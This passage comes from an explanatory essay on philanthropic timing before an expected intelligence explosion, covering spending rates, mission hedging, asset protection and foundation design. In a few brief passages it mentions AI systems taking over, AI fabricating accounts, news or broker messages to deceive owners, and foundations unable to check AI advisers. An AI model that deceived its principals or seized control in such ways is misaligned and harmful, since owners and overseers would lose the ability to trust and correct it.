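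MacAskill and Davidson also worry that other donors' new money might take the best opportunities, that a richer world might have fewer good ones, and that spending too much at once could attract grifters or distort a field. MacAskill's most serious worry is that learning to give well on a large scale may require successive real-world trials that more thinking can't speed up. Five successive six-month trials would take two and a half years however many AI researchers worked on them, which would be too slow if the explosion lasted two years.

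Some projects also need to start early because the physical work takes time. In a comment on the dispute, the forum user Denkenberger gives as examples growing plants in simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories. Denkenberger expects the risk of nuclear war and pandemics to be much higher around the time of AGI, so this work would have to be finished by then. MacAskill and Davidson accept that some good projects have long lead times, so the disagreement is over how large a share of a donor's money such projects could absorb.

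### What the critics dispute

Manifund, an organisation that helps donors fund projects, thinks a large donor should spend 30–50% of their money by the end of 2029. It has an interest in people giving sooner, but its main argument is easy to check. Suppose a donor could provide half of the field's funding this year by giving $1 billion. If the donor waits, the $1 billion might grow to $10 billion. But other donors' $100 billion a year, mostly still locked up in AI shares, would also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion a year. The donor's share of a year's funding would have fallen from 50% to about 1%.

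Investment returns cancel out in this example because the donor and everyone else earn them. The donor's share falls only because of the new $100 billion a year, which others can't yet spend. If the new money were $40 billion a year, the donor's later share would be 2.4%, still a twentyfold fall. Manifund's figures are rough, but they would have to be very wrong to reverse the conclusion. Its model assumes that a donor's influence is proportional to their share of funding and that funding is equally important each year. MacAskill could reply that funding would be much more important during the explosion, but it would have to be 50 times as important to make up for the fall from 50% to 1%.

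The argument also favors giving soon, because Anthropic's founders can't yet sell their shares and a donor with cash faces less competition now than in 2028. That advantage may soon end. Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, expects listings of AI companies to bring large sums to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its time and money. Dina adds that the movement is still recovering from the failure of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor. In 2022, charities that had planned around his future gifts lost that funding.

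A similar disappointment could affect most AI safety funding at once. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked several knowledgeable people how likely the leading AI companies were to lose, say, 80% of their value within two years. One reported that Claude had estimated 10%, and added that their own guess would, if anything, be higher. A 10% chance of losing 80% is an expected loss of only 8%, which is small beside a hoped-for tenfold return. But AI company employees, the OpenAI Foundation and, Chen suspects, the large individual donors Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz would all lose money at the same time. One of those Chen asked thought this might not matter much, because safety funding would do less good if AI had stalled. That is probably right about the most urgent research, but an organisation that had to dismiss its staff would find it hard to rebuild if progress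 resumed.

Manifund also objects to handing the work to AI. MacAskill suggests that a donor could even have an aligned AI run a foundation, and Manifund replies that giving such systems hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. Paying AI systems to do experiments needn't give them control of the budget, but the objection does identify a real difficulty. A foundation that depends on AI systems both to do the research and to judge the results may not be able to tell whether either is going well, like the trustees who could not check their AI adviser.

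Research done by AI would be harder to check in some areas than in others. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in a paper summarised by Forethought, separates alignment experiments from the conceptual work of deciding what people are aiming for and how to achieve it. People can often check an experiment by repeating it, but conceptual work relies more on judgement, so they would have more trouble telling whether an AI had done it well. This suggests spending more on human thinkers now and leaving more of the experimental work until AI labour is cheap.

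Manifund also argues that ordinary giving is much the same as preparing to give later. New organisations need time to work out what to do and earn trust, and donors need practice at choosing between them. A donor who makes grants now can see in two years which ones worked. MacAskill's worry about real-world learning supports this. If learning takes calendar time, the donors who have spent the most before the explosion starts will be best able to use its cheap labour.

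Manifund doubts that current opportunities can absorb only a few hundred million dollars a year. It expects candidates and their supporters to spend $20 billion on the 2026 American elections, and thinks it extremely valuable to have wise leaders in office during the intelligence explosion. But high spending doesn't show that there are many good opportunities. Campaigns compete with opponents who also raise money, so an extra $1 billion might mostly lead the other side to spend more. The example is better evidence that donors haven't looked very hard for ways to spend large sums.

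Carol N (2026) posted Manifund's *Contra MacAskill* on a discussion forum, where a commenter quoted a much harsher reply from Zvi, who calls MacAskill's position "bonkers". Zvi argues that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend as quickly as possible to make it go well. By the time the investments have paid off, he argues, everyone will be dead, humanity will have lost in some other way, or things will be going well and funding will be abundant. He objects to investing in AI in order to give later, which he thinks would speed up the technology that the donor is worried about, but he doesn't object to hedging or to saving for personal use.

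This is a strong argument against saving until after the transition, but a weaker one against MacAskill, who wants to spend most of the money while the outcome is still open. Zvi would have to show that the explosion will be too quick for donors to act, or that the crucial decisions will come before AI labour is cheap. His point about speeding up AI depends on whether the donor buys new shares, which gives the company money for computers, or existing shares from another investor, which affects the company only through its share price.

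The definition of "before" also matters more than it did in July. If the AI Futures Project's November forecast is right, much of the intelligence explosion could happen before the end of 2029. A donor who accepted that forecast and MacAskill's advice to spend most of the money during the explosion would have to spend far more than 5% by then. MacAskill and Manifund could recommend similar budgets for 2028 but disagree about 2026 and 2027.

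### Survival or a better future?

Carol N suggests that MacAskill and Zvi disagree about what varies most from one possible future to another. MacAskill thinks that even futures where humanity survives differ enormously in quality, so aiming for the best of them is worth more than preventing extinction. A donor with this "narrow target" view worries relatively less about survival and may see more clearly how to improve the future once the intelligence explosion has begun. The commenter who quoted Zvi noticed that MacAskill hardly talks about existential risk in the episode.

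The expected value of the future is P × Q, where P is the chance that humanity survives and Q is the average quality of the future if it does, with 1 as the best achievable. If P is 0.75 and Q is 0.2, the expected value is 0.15. Removing all risk to survival would add 0.05, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.6, twelve times as much. If Q were 0.9 instead, removing the risk would add 0.225, three times the 0.075 added by perfecting the future.

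The same idea changes the fifty-to-one result, which treats a surviving future as worth 1. If it is worth only 0.2 on average, a millionth of extra survival is worth 200 billionths. An altruist who controlled a share of the future would raise that share's value from 0.2 to 1, so the saver's 20 billionths would be worth 16 billionths. Giving would still be worth about 12 times as much as saving. The two would be equal if the average surviving future reached only about 2% of its potential.

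Money can also influence quality now, so a wide spread in quality does not by itself favour waiting. Lobbying companies about the values they give their AI, Kokotajlo's example, is one way to do this. In another paper that Forethought summarises, James Tillman warns that the behaviour companies choose for today's AI could carry over into much more capable systems through training data, company habits, and the expectations of users and the public. If so, intervening is cheapest while companies are making these early choices. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people can't always leave the hardest challenges to future AI systems, and suggests things to do now.

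Some questions about the quality of the future will only become clear later. For example, nobody can campaign yet on the details of a law about galaxies, because nobody knows who would write it. Donors who care most about quality may therefore have good reason to fund work on AI companies' present choices now and save some money for questions that governments have yet to face. MacAskill presents his *Better Futures* essays as complementary to work on avoiding catastrophe, so his view does not require donors to choose between improving the future and avoiding catastrophe.

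### How much to spend each year

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer 2022) presents a tool for calculating the best spending schedule for funders who want AGI to go well. It tentatively concludes that these funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%, when the actual rate was at most 3%. In most cases the best schedule did 5–15% better than a default of spending only investment income. That gain is modest given how much the schedules differ, so if the model is right, moderate errors in timing may matter less than the tone of the dispute suggests.

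Ignoring investment growth, spending 5% of what remains each year from 2027 to 2029 would use up 14% of the money, and spending 35% a year would use up 73%. Among the newer proposals, Manifund's 30–50% over those three years is equivalent to about 11–21% a year, well inside the 5–35% range. MacAskill's 5% is equivalent to 1.7% a year, less than the rate Cook and Corlouer considered too low. But their study came out a month before ChatGPT, when the amount of money available and the likely date of AGI both looked very different, so it can't determine how much to spend in 2027.

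A newer model deals with a similar timing question about AI companies' computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, while a regulator limits how much service customers lose and how long new capabilities can be delayed. Knowledge from safety research reduces danger in every later period, so earlier research reduces danger for longer. In the main version of the model, it is best to move computing power from customers to safety research early on, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower.

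The model doesn't cover when donors should give, but its results suggest that influencing companies could be worth more than funding research directly. Suppose a $100 million campaign raised the chance that the industry would adopt such a rule by one percentage point, and that the rule would cut the risk by 11 points. The campaign would then cut the risk by 0.11 points on average, or 11 millionths per $1 million, eleven times as much as in the comment-thread calculation. The one-point figure is invented, and companies might adopt the rule without the campaign. Gan also finds that committing a fixed share to safety before anyone knows which safety methods will work loses little, unless the safety work also advances capability. That weakens a common argument for waiting to learn more.

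A simple model of a single large donor shows how far apart MacAskill and Manifund really are. Suppose that spending a sum m before the explosion does A√m of good and spending it during the explosion does B√m, so that quadrupling a sum only doubles the good it does. Money that waits grows by a factor G. A donor who starts with 1 and spends a fraction x early does

A√x + B√(G(1 − x))

of good in total, and the best choice of x satisfies

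x/(1 − x) = A²/(B²G).

For each fraction spent early, this gives the ratio A/B that would make that fraction the right choice. A/B is how many times as much good a given sum does before the explosion as during it.

| Fraction spent early | A/B if money grows tenfold | A/B if money grows a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (MacAskill's draft) | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 30% (Manifund, low) | 2.1 | 6.5 |
| 50% (Manifund, high) | 3.2 | 10 |

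At any growth rate, the two sides' estimates of how much good early money does differ by a factor of roughly 3 to 4.5. That is a small disagreement given how little anyone knows about this. Zvi's disagreement is much larger. Someone who thought a given sum did 50 times as much good before the explosion would spend more than 99% of the money early, even if it could grow tenfold.

MacAskill thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, such as someone with $10,000. This is probably partly because they don't run out of good things to fund. The square roots in the model describe someone who gives so much that each extra dollar does noticeably less good, and a shortage of staff also begins to matter at that scale. A small gift can go entirely to the best opportunity available, and an existing organisation can use it without hiring anyone. If large donors follow MacAskill's advice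 and hold most of their money back, they will leave more of those opportunities open to small donors.

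## What could a saver do to make wealth more likely to last?

A donor who decides to hold some money back still has to choose what to buy, where to keep it and who will control it. Each choice mostly affects one factor in the formula V = p × s × b, but raising one factor often lowers another. For example, concentrating on AI shares may raise s, but it lowers p by exposing the money to any law aimed at AI companies.

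### Assets that pay most when money does most good

Savings do more good on average if s is large in the same futures in which b is large. In mission hedging, a charity tries to arrange this by buying assets that gain most when the problem it fights gets worse. According to the American Economic Association (2019), the economist Brigitte Roth Tran got the idea from the controversy over the Gates Foundation's investments in Exxon and Shell, which led to calls for the foundation to sell. *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran 2015) showed that a charity might do better to buy more of such shares if their returns rise with the harm it fights.

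*A generalized strategy of mission hedging* extends the idea to AI and illustrates it with a climate charity that has $1 million. An ordinary portfolio earns $50,000 whatever happens. Oil shares earn $10,000 if warming is mild and $60,000 if it is severe, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Each $1,000 spent buys 10 years of healthy life if warming is mild and 100 if it is severe. On average, the ordinary portfolio buys 2,750 years and the oil shares buy 3,050, even though the oil shares earn 30% less.

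The result depends on the assumption that money does ten times as much good under severe warming. If it does k times as much good, oil shares are the better choice only when 10 + 60k is greater than 50 + 50k, which means k must be above 4.

It is less clear that k is above 1 for AI. One argument that it is above 1 is that safety research is like drawing ideas from an urn. If AI advances quickly, researchers get fewer draws before dangerous systems arrive, so each extra draw matters more. But very fast progress might leave no time to spend the money, and nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out.

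The case is weaker still because so much charitable wealth is already in OpenAI and Anthropic shares that altruists as a group have made this bet. If AI shares collapse, a donor who holds something else could keep safety organisations open when few others can. Mission hedging looks better for a charity that helps workers who lose their jobs to AI, because few of the new AI donors focus on that cause.

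*Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* uses data up to April 2022 to compare AI-related shares with a broadly diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money, as investments for AI safety donors. Hedging with AI-related shares is better only if AI progress varies enough from year to year and the shares track it closely enough.

| Yearly variation in AI progress (standard deviation) | Correlation the shares would need |
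|---|---|
| 20% | about 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| Below 10% | No plausible correlation is enough |

Estimates of the variation run from 4% to 20%. Chip makers' shares had a correlation of only 0.17 with progress on AI benchmarks, barely above the 0.15 for the S&P 500. The essay concludes, with 70% confidence, that safety donors should not move more money into such a hedge.

Investors may now be able to buy shares that follow AI progress more closely than those available in 2022, when AI was a small part of what large technology companies did and Anthropic was more than four years from listing. The losses at Situational Awareness in July 2026 also showed that an investor who is right about AI can still lose money by borrowing. The essay accepts that investors who face strict limits on borrowing should probably hedge, and after July most charities may face such limits. Donors who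 think AI shares are too cheap have a reason to buy them apart from hedging.

### Does buying AI shares speed up AI?

A saver who buys AI shares might hasten the danger that the money is supposed to reduce. *Investing in light of AI risk* explains that a company with a higher share price can raise money on better terms, buy other firms with its own shares, and pay its staff in shares instead of cash. The usual reply is that someone else will buy whatever an altruist refuses to own, so refusing hardly changes the price.

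The few estimates of the effect are rough. The 2022 essay on hedging mentions an unpublished calculation by Jonathan Harris, who found that refusing to own a company's shares has a real but negligible effect, and an analysis by Paul Christiano that is more favourable to selling. In the comments on *A generalized strategy of mission hedging*, a reader estimated that investors would have to sacrifice around $10 billion to reduce the largest technology companies' output by 1%. At that rate, a donor who sacrificed $1 million would slow them by one part in a million, or about five minutes in ten years. These companies are much larger now, so the effect is probably even smaller.

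The effect is larger when the money goes straight to a young company that might not otherwise find it. Trammell and Patel also expect the best returns from early private investments, so the investments most likely to raise a saver's share of wealth are the ones most likely to speed up AI. *Investing in light of AI risk* looks for assets without this drawback, and one of its suggestions is to buy and store metals such as gallium and germanium. Miners produce these as by-products of other metals and can't easily supply more, so hoarding them would make data centres slightly more expensive. But as with shares, one saver's purchases would hardly matter, and a fund would be relying on a few obscure metals to hold its value.

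Large holdings also create a conflict of interest. A foundation with most of its assets in one AI company loses money if it successfully campaigns for rules that restrain the company, so its trustees may find reasons to fund something else.

### Spreading assets and shortening the chain

Trammell and Patel advise investors who fear a tax or a shock in one country to prefer mobile capital that won't soon run short of natural resources, especially when choosing investments that are hard to sell. Computers fit this description better than a mine, because an owner can move them or buy their replacements elsewhere. Spreading assets across countries addresses the same risk, but it improves p less than many people assume.

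Suppose each of five countries has an independent 20% chance of confiscating everything within its borders. A saver with everything in one country has a 20% chance of losing it all. Splitting the wealth equally among the five cuts that chance to about 0.03%, but raises the chance of losing at least a fifth to 67%. The saver keeps 80% on average in both cases, so p is the same.

Whether spreading wealth across countries is worthwhile therefore depends on the saver's aims. A charity with staff to pay gains a lot from almost never losing everything, but an altruist who values each extra dollar equally gains nothing from this. Spreading raises p only if the owner can react, for instance by moving the other four fifths after the first seizure. It also offers little protection against events that affect every country at once, such as a takeover by AI systems.

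Law and war also limit the strategy. A charity's home legislature can tax what it owns anywhere, so protecting its wealth might require separate foundations in several countries, whose trustees could come to pursue different aims. In a war, the foreign holdings would be the first at risk.

How shares are held also affects whether a saver keeps them. Most investors in listed American shares hold them through a nominee called Cede & Co., which appears on the companies' registers in their place. The investor has a claim on a broker, which has a claim further up the chain. In 2022, European sanctions on Russia's central securities depository cut millions of ordinary Russians off from foreign shares they had bought through it, even though the companies had not repudiated the shares. If each of four links in a chain independently has a 2% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is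 about 8%. A saver can shorten the chain by registering shares directly with the company, but then has no broker to notice a fraud or help recover a lost account.

Savers also need to know what is happening to their investments. A controlling shareholder could arrange for a related company to buy out small investors at a low price, and describe the deal in documents too complex for them to assess. AI could fabricate accounts, news reports or a broker's messages so convincingly that an owner would not know whether to sue. Kulveit, commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay, predicts that AI systems will have an information advantage over human owners. Keeping independent records and getting advice from more than one source would help against crude fraud, but neither would help much if every adviser relied on the same AI.

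### Binding a fund to its purpose

Some donors worry more about their own future judgement, or their successors', than about confiscation. MacAskill and Davidson discuss irrevocably giving the money to a foundation with a fixed constitution, which protects b from value drift. This doesn't raise s, and it may lower p, because a new regime could seize a foundation's assets as easily as the French revolutionaries seized the Church's.

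Founders Pledge (2020), a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, planned a fund that might invest for centuries. It wanted the fund to be a separate legal entity with a legally fixed, purely moral objective of providing the greatest benefit to all sentient beings, whenever and wherever they exist. The objective would not mention investing, so that trustees could change strategy. *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* describes the smaller version that the charity launched after nearly two years of work. The fund started with $1 million as a special trust inside the charity's British arm, and until it becomes independent it will depend partly on the charity, which it is meant to outlast.

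Beryl Buck's will shows the risk of a narrower purpose. In 1975 Buck left shares in a small oil company to help needy people in Marin County, California. The San Francisco Foundation's *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust* gives their value at the time as about $7.6 million. Shell bought the company in 1979, and by the early 1980s the trust had grown 47-fold to $360 million, within the 10 to 100 times MacAskill and Davidson expect from AI. The trust then had about $30 million a year to spend in what the Los Angeles Times' *Settlement Reached in Legal Battle Over $420-Million Charitable Trust* called the second wealthiest county in the nation, and some of that money paid for a bicycle path.

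In 1984 the San Francisco Foundation, which ran the trust, asked a court to let it spend the trust's money outside Marin County. It argued that the restriction had become "impracticable, inexpedient and inefficient", according to Marin Community Foundation's *Our History*. The county and local charities opposed the request. The 1986 settlement kept the money in Marin, under a new foundation.

OpenAI's purpose, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, was much broader, and people fought over it too. In April 2025, a public letter whose signers included three Nobel laureates urged the attorneys general of Delaware and California to stop a plan to move control of the business away from the nonprofit (Weiss 2026). The restructuring that OpenAI completed that October left the nonprofit in formal control but replaced investors' capped returns with ordinary shares. In both cases the dispute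 began after the assets had become so valuable that changing the rules was worth a lawsuit.

The country where a saver sets up a foundation or other nonprofit affects how well its purpose lasts. According to Eldar and Orberg, American law strictly limits private foundations' control of businesses, but lets other nonprofits control them with few safeguards against the influence of outside investors. British and European law lets foundations own companies more freely and adds oversight to protect their social mission.

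Suppose drift alone has a 2% chance each year of making a fund useless to its founder. An unbound fund then keeps 82% of its expected value after ten years and 55% after thirty. Binding the fund to a fixed purpose removes the drift, but suppose there is a 50% chance that events make that purpose obsolete, and the fund then does only a fifth as much good. A bound fund keeps 60% of its expected value over either period, which is slightly better than an unbound fund over thirty years and clearly worse over ten.

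A fast transition weakens the case for binding. If a century of technological change arrives in ten years, a fixed purpose has to hold up through a century of surprises, while the donor ages only ten years. Sudden wealth might also make people drift faster, but a broad purpose like the one Founders Pledge planned seems safer than a specific one.

AI managers might help. Trammell and Patel think it may be much easier to commit AI agents than people to a policy, and an AI could also apply a broad purpose to situations that no lawyer had foreseen. But an AI with narrow instructions would follow them more strictly than any human trustee, which would repeat the Buck Trust's problem. If the instructions were broad, the AI would have to use its own judgement, and the founder would be relying on it having been successfully aligned.

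### Resources other than money

Rudolf advises putting social connections above money because they are useful in more possible futures. In a very political world, where rulers decide who gets what, money alone might not help, but knowing the right people could. Friends make life better now and are valuable in any future where humans survive. Rudolf also expects people to compete for status even more through their relationships once work no longer confers it.

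This is good advice for a person but harder for a fund to follow. A donor can't leave friendships to a foundation, and nobody knows yet who would be in charge under a new regime, so nobody knows which connections would protect property. Political standing is somewhat easier to pass on, since an organisation can keep the trust of legislators after its founder dies. Skills are the least durable if AI does nearly all work, though skill in choosing projects and judging AI's results could matter a great deal during the transition.

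Computing power would protect against a particular failure of b. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that the American government might restrict sales of the most capable AI even to its own citizens. A donor who had saved to buy AI labour during the intelligence explosion might then have the money but be unable to buy it. Owning chips, or a contract for their use, would help only if the donor could also get good models to run on them. Chips are also a poor long-term store of wealth, since at a loss of 30% a year they are worth 17% of their price after five years.

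People could also agree now on how to divide resources that nobody controls yet. Countries signed the Outer Space Treaty two years before anyone walked on the Moon, and it is probably easier to agree to share something before anyone knows who will win it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* includes draft treaty text for a project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which countries jointly owned communications satellites. The project's design avoids locking in major decisions where possible, which makes the treaty easier to sign but gives savers less certainty about what they would own.

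### Measures that would protect many savers at once

Under Bostrom's proposal, one or more companies would lead the development of AGI under government rules, and people and governments all over the world, including America's rivals, could buy their shares. Governments would promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the companies or tax them punitively. The companies would use every legal means to deter expropriation. They would also place data centres in several countries, which could seize them if the American government broke its promise.

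Wide ownership is meant to raise p by giving powerful people a personal reason to defend the rules that also protect small shareholders. Bostrom compares AGI companies with arms manufacturers, which protect themselves partly by spreading factories across politically important districts. AGI companies would employ few people and might be blamed for mass unemployment, so they would need shareholders to provide the political support that arms manufacturers get from their workers.

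The protection may be weak, because most people own few shares or none. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, Bostrom puts world share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would be less equal, at 0.96, which is a fairness argument against nationalisation. But a majority of voters could still turn against a promise to spare shareholders from heavy taxes. Bostrom suggests that sovereign wealth funds and charities could buy shares for people too poor to invest. He calls the model "basically the status quo" and proposes it tentatively, mainly for the period before full superintelligence.

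Smaller reforms would give ordinary savers access to returns that now go mainly to large investors. Trammell and Patel suggest letting some banks invest deposits more freely, with stronger deposit insurance, and making it easier for fast-growing firms to list on the stock market.

A public wealth fund that pays citizens directly would give people without savings a reason to defend ownership. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and in a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters opposed spending some of the fund's earnings on government. Public support did not stop the governor from cutting the dividend by about half in 2016, and legislators have argued over its size almost every year since.

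Existing owners could gain from giving up part of their holdings if it made the rest more secure. Suppose they have an 80% chance of keeping their property. If they hand 5% of their shares to a public fund, they gain on average as long as that chance rises above about 84%. If they hand over half, the chance has to more than double, which is possible only if it started below 50%.
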